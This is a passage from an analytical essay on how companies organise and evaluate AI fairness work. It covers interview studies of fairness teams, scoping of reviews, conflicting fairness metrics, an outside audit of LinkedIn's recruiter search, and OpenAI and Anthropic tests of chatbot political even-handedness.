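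Boufaied and colleagues also found that requirements tended to emerge from the data instead of guiding its collection. Two practitioners in Ecuador, both working mainly in telecommunications, show how this can hide a value judgment. One had too few examples of customers with incomes above ten million dollars and treated them as outliers. The other found that a dataset from the United States led a model to make mistakes about Black people in Ecuador, and said that the company had its own team to create and label more data. Both had the same technical problem, a group with too few examples. The data doesn't show that ignoring very rich customers may be reasonable while ignoring Black customers would not be. The practitioners had to know, or be told, which shortages mattered.

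This is only a weak test of whether dividing the work does harm. Boufaied and colleagues did not compare companies with and without separate fairness teams, and small teams differ from large ones in many other ways. They also explained fairness to participants who were unfamiliar with it, which may have influenced the later answers. Even so, the interviews make it hard to believe that engineers would take care of fairness if the company left it to them.

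### Time, training and power

Deng and colleagues' review gives the best idea of how common these problems are. More than 120 of its 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work, and more than 120 report that practitioners lack expertise or training. At least 81 studies must therefore report both, so it is hard to tell which problem caused the harm. The figures also count studies rather than companies, so a problem that researchers often ask about will appear in many studies even if it is no worse than others.

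Few of these studies could show cause and effect. Interviews were included in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. Most examined older kinds of predictive system rather than generative AI, and 130 included participants from the United States, compared with nine from Asia. The studies provide good evidence of what frustrates practitioners but much weaker evidence of which arrangement works best.

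Among these findings, a problem that would remain even if everyone had enough time, training and authority is more likely to come from the division of labor.

| Finding | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| Fairness staff commented on outdated designs (Yan and colleagues) | The split, made worse by joining late |
| Engineers filled in ethics forms although a colleague knew the customers better (Widder and Nafus) | The split |
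| Engineers could decline the fairness team's advice (Yan and colleagues) | Lack of power |
| 16 of 26 practitioners left fairness out of trade-offs with performance and deadlines (Boufaied and colleagues) | Low priority |
| Practitioners used metrics they did not understand (Deng and colleagues) | Lack of training |
| Responsible AI staff had to work within product teams' budgets and timetables (Deng and colleagues) | Lack of time and power |

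Most of the problems caused by the split occur because information reaches the person who needs it late or in the wrong form. Companies can reduce these problems by meeting earlier and keeping better records, without giving the same people both jobs. Merging the two teams would probably not solve the other problems, such as an engineer having only four hours a week for fairness work.

Developments since 2023 support the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues found that companies had created more specialist positions, and that recent studies describe more regular fairness testing than earlier ones, sometimes starting when a team first defines its problem. Fairness work has therefore become more divided and, in some respects, better. The specialists may not have caused the improvement, since regulation and public concern grew over the same period, but they don't seem to have made the work worse.

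### Four working arrangements

Suppose an audit finds that a harassment-detection model follows the company's written rule equally well for every group, but members of one community still complain because the rule forbids a slur they use affectionately among themselves. Any fault would be in the rule, so the engineers have nothing to fix in the model. How the company handles the complaint depends on how it has assigned its fairness work.

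| Arrangement | Who answers value questions | Who may reopen a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Central fairness team | Product owners, with advice and common standards from the team | The product owner, unless the team has the right to demand a review |
| Specialists inside product teams | The product lead, with a specialist in the room | The product lead, at the specialist's request |
| Review board | Members from several departments, and sometimes from outside | The board, if somebody brings the case back |
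| Written record with a named owner | The person named for each choice | The named owner, at anyone's request |

A central team can notice when two products receive the same complaint about the same slur, and can recommend one answer for both. It can also keep scarce experts together. Its weakness, as Yan and colleagues' practitioners described, is that it may arrive late with advice that others can ignore, and then can only hope that someone will reconsider the rule. A company could fix this without letting the team make the decision, by requiring the rule's owner to answer the team's question by a certain date and give reasons.

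A specialist who works inside the product team would hear about the slur sooner and would know the current design. This arrangement is also the most likely to catch a change of goal as it happens, because the specialist is in the meeting where somebody suggests predicting something easier. But a specialist who reports to the product lead depends on someone whose success may depend on launching in July. Deng and colleagues found that leadership often resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. It would help if the specialist also reported to someone outside the product, who would at least find out when the lead refused to reopen a question.

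Companies sometimes get this arrangement by accident, when an engineer or designer volunteers to connect the two sides. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that these volunteers got little recognition and faced unreasonable expectations, because they already had full-time jobs. A company that relies on volunteers also loses the connection whenever a volunteer leaves.

A review board can include people whom neither the engineers nor the product owner would normally meet, such as members of the community that uses the slur, so it comes closest of the four to what *Understanding Risk* recommended. Deng and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hadley and others for algorithm review boards, modeled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. They report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, funding or a place in the development process. A board is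 also too slow to rule on individual posts and considers only cases brought to it, so analysts need the right to refer a case without their manager's permission.

The cheapest arrangement is to write down each value choice with the name of the person responsible for it. For the slur, the entry might look like this:

- Choice: the rule forbids this word whoever uses it.
- Reason: reviewers usually can't tell whether the writer belongs to the community.
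- Owner: the head of harassment policy.
- Reopen if: a test shows that reviewers can tell in most cases, or the word accounts for more than 5% of complaints.

An analyst who finds that the word accounts for 8% of complaints then knows whom to tell, and the owner cannot reply that the matter is closed.

The record is useful only if its owner has authority over the choice, not just the form. Widder and Nafus's contractors could fill in documents about a model but could hardly have changed what it was for. Deng and colleagues report that companies are often unclear about who is responsible for documentation, and that practitioners worry it will become box-ticking. Teams also can't record choices they don't notice making. An organization could catch some of these by requiring a new entry whenever a team changes its target variable, its definition of an error or the groups it compares, because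 engineers can recognize such changes without knowing whether they matter morally.

None of these studies compares the four arrangements directly, and a company can combine them. A large company might have specialists in its product teams keep the records, a central team look for conflicts between them, and a board settle the few conflicts that affect many people. A startup with eight employees can't staff a board or a central team, but it can still record who chose its cost ratio and what finding would make that person reconsider it.

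## How fairness work is scoped and evaluated

How a company assigns fairness questions affects how much of a system each review covers. Engineers responsible for a model will usually review the model. In hiring, they might check whether a score means the same thing for women and men. A review of the product would also cover how recruiters see the results and whether candidates can correct their profiles. A review of the institution around the product would cover what happens to candidates in interviews and job offers, which employers control. Facebook's levels and LinkedIn's two halves provide for reviews of models and products, but neither clearly assigns anyone to check what employers or other outsiders do next.

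### What a review of the model leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them. Researchers fall into the paper's "framing trap" when they leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair.

One of their examples is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its developer might guarantee that certain thresholds will keep racial disparities below some limit. But judges decide who goes to jail, and they follow such tools only some of the time. Suppose the tool recommends jail for 30% of defendants in each of two groups, and judges accept all of these recommendations. They also jail 10% of the people in group A whom the tool would release, and 25% of those in group B. The courts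 then jail 37% of group A and 47.5% of group B, although the tool recommends jail equally often for both.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes research finding that risk assessment in Kentucky helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this difference in how judges responded to it.

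A narrow review can also miss that a tool doesn't work. Narayanan writes that vendors of hiring software advertise the bias audits they have passed but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether their products predict job performance. A program that picked applicants at random would have equal error rates for women and men, apart from chance differences, so it could pass an audit that checked only whether those rates were equal. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background raised the applicant's score.

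### Conflicts between fairness measures

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between error-rate parity and predictive parity looks inescapable only because researchers study decisions in isolation. The conflict depends on a difference in the groups' base rates that arose before the decision, and it matters so much because of what happens to people afterwards.

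Green wants reviewers to first ask whether the difference reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If either is true, they should look for reforms that would narrow the difference or reduce the harm, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. If neither is true, Green accepts the usual mathematical tests.

For pretrial detention, better access to education and housing could narrow the difference by reducing crime in disadvantaged communities. Courts could reduce the harm by jailing fewer people, whatever their risk. Green notes that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms could help clear old criminal records or direct support to people at high risk.

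Green's best argument for looking beyond the decision starts from a hypothetical tool that predicts every case in the COMPAS data correctly. Such a tool would satisfy both sides of that dispute, since it would make no errors. But it would label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants high-risk, because those are the shares who reoffended. If courts jailed everyone with that label, they would jail a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, partly because of conditions that past discrimination had created.

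Green gives good reasons not to treat the choice between two measures as the whole fairness question, but widening the review does not remove the mathematical conflict between them, so somebody still has to choose. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, while milder consequences would only make it less important. Improving housing takes years, and a court with a hearing tomorrow still needs a threshold if it uses the tool.

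### Why a review needs a boundary

A fairness review with no boundary could never be finished. It wouldn't make sense to ask a LinkedIn engineer to find out whether women have had a fair chance to study engineering, because the engineer couldn't know when the work was complete and would have no authority to act on the answer.

Selbst and colleagues largely accept this. They call designing for every social circumstance "an overwhelming and impossible task". Instead, they recommend that a review include at least one technical element and one social element, and that researchers state the limits of their fairness guarantee. Green also concedes that his questions are difficult and politically contested.

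For a harassment model, the social element might be the people who handle appeals. If they restore wrongly removed posts within an hour in one language and within a week in another, the model's error rates can be equal across both languages and won't show that users of the second are treated worse. Checking how the next person acts on a system's output takes a manageable amount of extra work, and in Kentucky it would have shown how differently judges were responding.

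Some fairness questions will still be too large for any team in a company to answer. In 2016, an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighborhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should settle how far Amazon ought to make up for past injustice. A review team can measure the gap and record that it has not answered the larger question, so that readers don't assume somebody has.

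Setting the boundary of a fairness review is a normative decision because it determines whose treatment the reviewers will examine. Selbst and colleagues observe that teams often make this choice by accident, based on what data they can get.

### Three verdicts

Someone who reads that a system is "fair" might take this to mean any of three things:

- The system meets its stated goal.
- The goal is defensible.
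- The people affected end up with fair treatment.

Measurement can show whether a system meets a defined goal. Deciding whether that goal is defensible requires moral argument as well as facts about who gains and loses. Deciding whether people end up being treated fairly also requires a moral standard, and evidence about what happened to them after the system produced its output.

LinkedIn's 2019 account of its recruiter search shows how a company can establish only that a system meets its goal, yet report that it treats people fairly. Geyik and colleagues openly describe the goal of gender-representative lists as a position LinkedIn took, partly because its customers wanted to find diverse candidates. The share of searches with representative results rose to 95%, which is good evidence that the software did what LinkedIn wanted. But Geyik and colleagues also describe their method as a framework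 for "ensuring fairness in the hiring domain".

The experiment counted recruiters' messages, not hires, and the published results do not break the messages down by candidates' gender. Suppose a recruiter's first page used to show 5 women and 20 men, and now shows 10 women and 15 men. If the recruiter still contacts one woman and four men, the list is more representative but the women are no better off. If the recruiter now contacts two women and three men, the change has helped women. The recruiter sends five messages in both cases, so LinkedIn's finding that the total hardly changed does not show whether women benefited.

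### An outside audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search

Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested whether the lists still met LinkedIn's goal. Their independent audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

The auditors worked without LinkedIn's knowledge, using Recruiter Lite, a limited version of the product that costs $170 a month. It shows no more than 1,000 candidates per search and only shows profiles of people within three connections of the account holder, a group the auditors estimate at about 4.5 million people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches from New York State and collected the rankings of around 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used ordinary job titles. For the other 38, an OpenAI model turned real job postings into search terms, which the auditors narrowed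 until they could see the whole list of candidates.

The auditors inferred gender from first names, using US Social Security records and two commercial services, and could not label 2.3% of candidates. Two of them also judged the gender of 5,700 people from full names and, where available, profile pictures, and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time.

One of their measures was LinkedIn's own. A group's skew in the first k places is

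skew = ln(group's share of the first k places / group's share of all matching candidates)

If women are 40% of the matching candidates but hold 8 of the first 25 places (32%), their skew is ln(0.32/0.40), or −0.22. A skew of zero means a group's share of the places equals its share of the candidates. MinSkew is the skew of the worst-represented group. In LinkedIn's 2018 experiment, the average MinSkew for the first 100 places improved from −0.259 to −0.011, so the worse-represented gender went from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%.

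The audit found larger gaps. In nearly every search for a specific position, women held less than their share of the first 25 places. The shortfall had almost disappeared by about the 75th place, but recruiters usually start at the top and may never get that far. In 12 searches where less than 1% of candidates were hidden, MinSkew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure of −0.011 for the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 places.

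That comparison is good evidence that these lists did not meet the standard LinkedIn had reported, but it doesn't by itself show a bias against women. MinSkew can never be above zero, so chance alone makes its average negative. If half the matching candidates were women and a coin toss decided the gender of each of the first 25, MinSkew would average about −0.19. The evidence of a disadvantage for women is that they were nearly always the underrepresented group.

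LinkedIn and the auditors could both have reported their results correctly. LinkedIn averaged over searches by hundreds of thousands of recruiters in 2018, while the auditors made this comparison on a dozen searches from one state in 2025. LinkedIn may have changed its software since, or Recruiter Lite may work differently. Mislabeled genders are a less likely explanation, because random mistakes would affect the rest of a list as much as the top. If LinkedIn's published re-ranking rule had applied to these lists with these labels, women would never have been a whole place short of their share.

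Both sides used the same target and the same formula, so this part of their disagreement is about facts. LinkedIn could help settle it by publishing current figures for similar searches.

Another part of the question is which standard of fairness to apply. The auditors repeated searches over five days and calculated churn, the share of each group's candidates who had dropped out of the top places since the first day. In both the top 25 and the top 50, women's churn was about seven percentage points higher than men's. A candidate who drops out midweek is less likely to hear from a recruiter than one who stays all week. The auditors could not tell whether people had dropped out because they had found jobs or because the software had reordered the list. They found no mention of unequal churn in LinkedIn's public statements, so LinkedIn could accept their numbers and still deny that fairness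 requires equal churn.

A supporter of predictive parity might reject both representation and churn as the main test. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), another LinkedIn study, compared the outcomes of women and men with the same score. It found that an old version of the model that suggests new connections underrated women. The auditors could not run this test on recruiter search because they could not see candidates' scores or outcomes.

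### Testing chatbots for political even-handedness

Companies that test recruiter search for fairness can at least use the pool of matching candidates as a target. Companies that test chatbots for political bias have no such pool, so their results depend more on how they define fair treatment.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, counts five kinds of conduct as bias:

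- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when the user didn't ask for one side
- declining a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions to test its models for political bias. The questions covered 100 topics from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 meant no bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more bias from the models than emotionally charged conservative ones.

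A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) took a different approach, comparing answers to pairs of requests from opposite sides. For example, one request might concern Democratic healthcare policy and the other Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's main score is the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It scores refusals and the mention of opposing views separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models on 1,350 pairs:

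| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

If Anthropic had ranked the models by how often they mentioned opposing views, Claude Opus 4.1 would have come first at 46%, ahead of Grok 4 at 34%.

Anthropic and OpenAI could reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answers angry liberals with liberal anger and angry conservatives with conservative anger, always with equal length and equally good evidence. It could do well on Anthropic's main score because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI would count each answer as biased for amplifying the user's view. If a chatbot asked to argue for each side instead writes three careful paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other, Anthropic would mark the pair down. OpenAI's grader might find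 nothing wrong with either answer because it scores each answer separately.

Other researchers have used other definitions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a comparison of about 148,000 AI-generated texts with the positions of Swedish parties on 107 issues. Most models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. If the parties moved, the same texts might no longer be in the middle. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that the middle isn't neutral either, because moderate opinions are also political positions. Andrew Hall and two coauthors had users judge the models' slant instead. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning.

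Each published result combines a measurement with a definition:

| Result | What the researchers measured | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models are about 30% less biased than earlier ones (OpenAI) | The grader's scores for new and old models | Which kinds of conduct count as bias |
| Less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of bias (OpenAI) | The share of sampled responses with signs of bias | To count all responses, including those that have nothing to do with politics |
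| Claude Opus 4.1 is even-handed in 95% of pairs (Anthropic) | How many pairs the grader passed | That both sides should get similar depth, engagement and evidence, and that every pair counts equally |
| Most models are near the middle (Chalmers) | Whether texts supported or opposed each proposal | To find the middle from Swedish parties' positions |

OpenAI attributes the 0.01% figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. At that rate, up to 1% of ChatGPT's political responses could be biased if 1% of all its responses concerned politics, or up to 10% if only 0.1% did.

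How answers are graded implicitly sets part of the definition of fairness. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of answers for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, but their results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as equal treatment. OpenAI had a related difficulty, because its grader found some bias even in the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity.

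Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that adding requirements would make any model less likely to pass. It says it chose "a happy medium" between thoroughness and achievability.

The companies also scoped their tests differently. OpenAI left out web search, although the sources a chatbot selects can slant an answer. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions it gives the model on Claude.ai, which tell it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any such instructions. Claude's 95% is therefore closer to a product score than GPT-5's 89%, which is a score for the model alone. Both companies evaluated what chatbots write, so their results don't show whether the answers give voters a fairer picture of an election.

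In October 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports finding no pair count, grader or margin of error for the new figure. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the rise from 95% came from better models, easier questions or a more lenient grader. The site's own test found two of the Claude models even-handed in 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so this test can neither confirm nor refute the 99%.

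### What an evaluation report should state

To let readers separate what the evaluators measured from what they decided, a report should state:

- what the review covered, including the version and settings, and the most important thing it left out
- the standard, who chose it and why, and who will answer objections to it
- how the evaluators selected cases, assigned people to groups and judged the results, and how often the judges disagreed
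- what each percentage is a percentage of, and its margin of error
- whether the result would change under the most plausible rival standard
- whether the evidence shows that the system meets its goal, that the goal is defensible, or that people end up with fair treatment

LinkedIn's 2019 report already contained much of this. LinkedIn could have added that the experiment did not show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women. It could also have described the result as representative search lists instead of fairness in hiring. Someone who thought LinkedIn had chosen the wrong goal could then have accepted the 95% figure without agreeing that the lists were fair.
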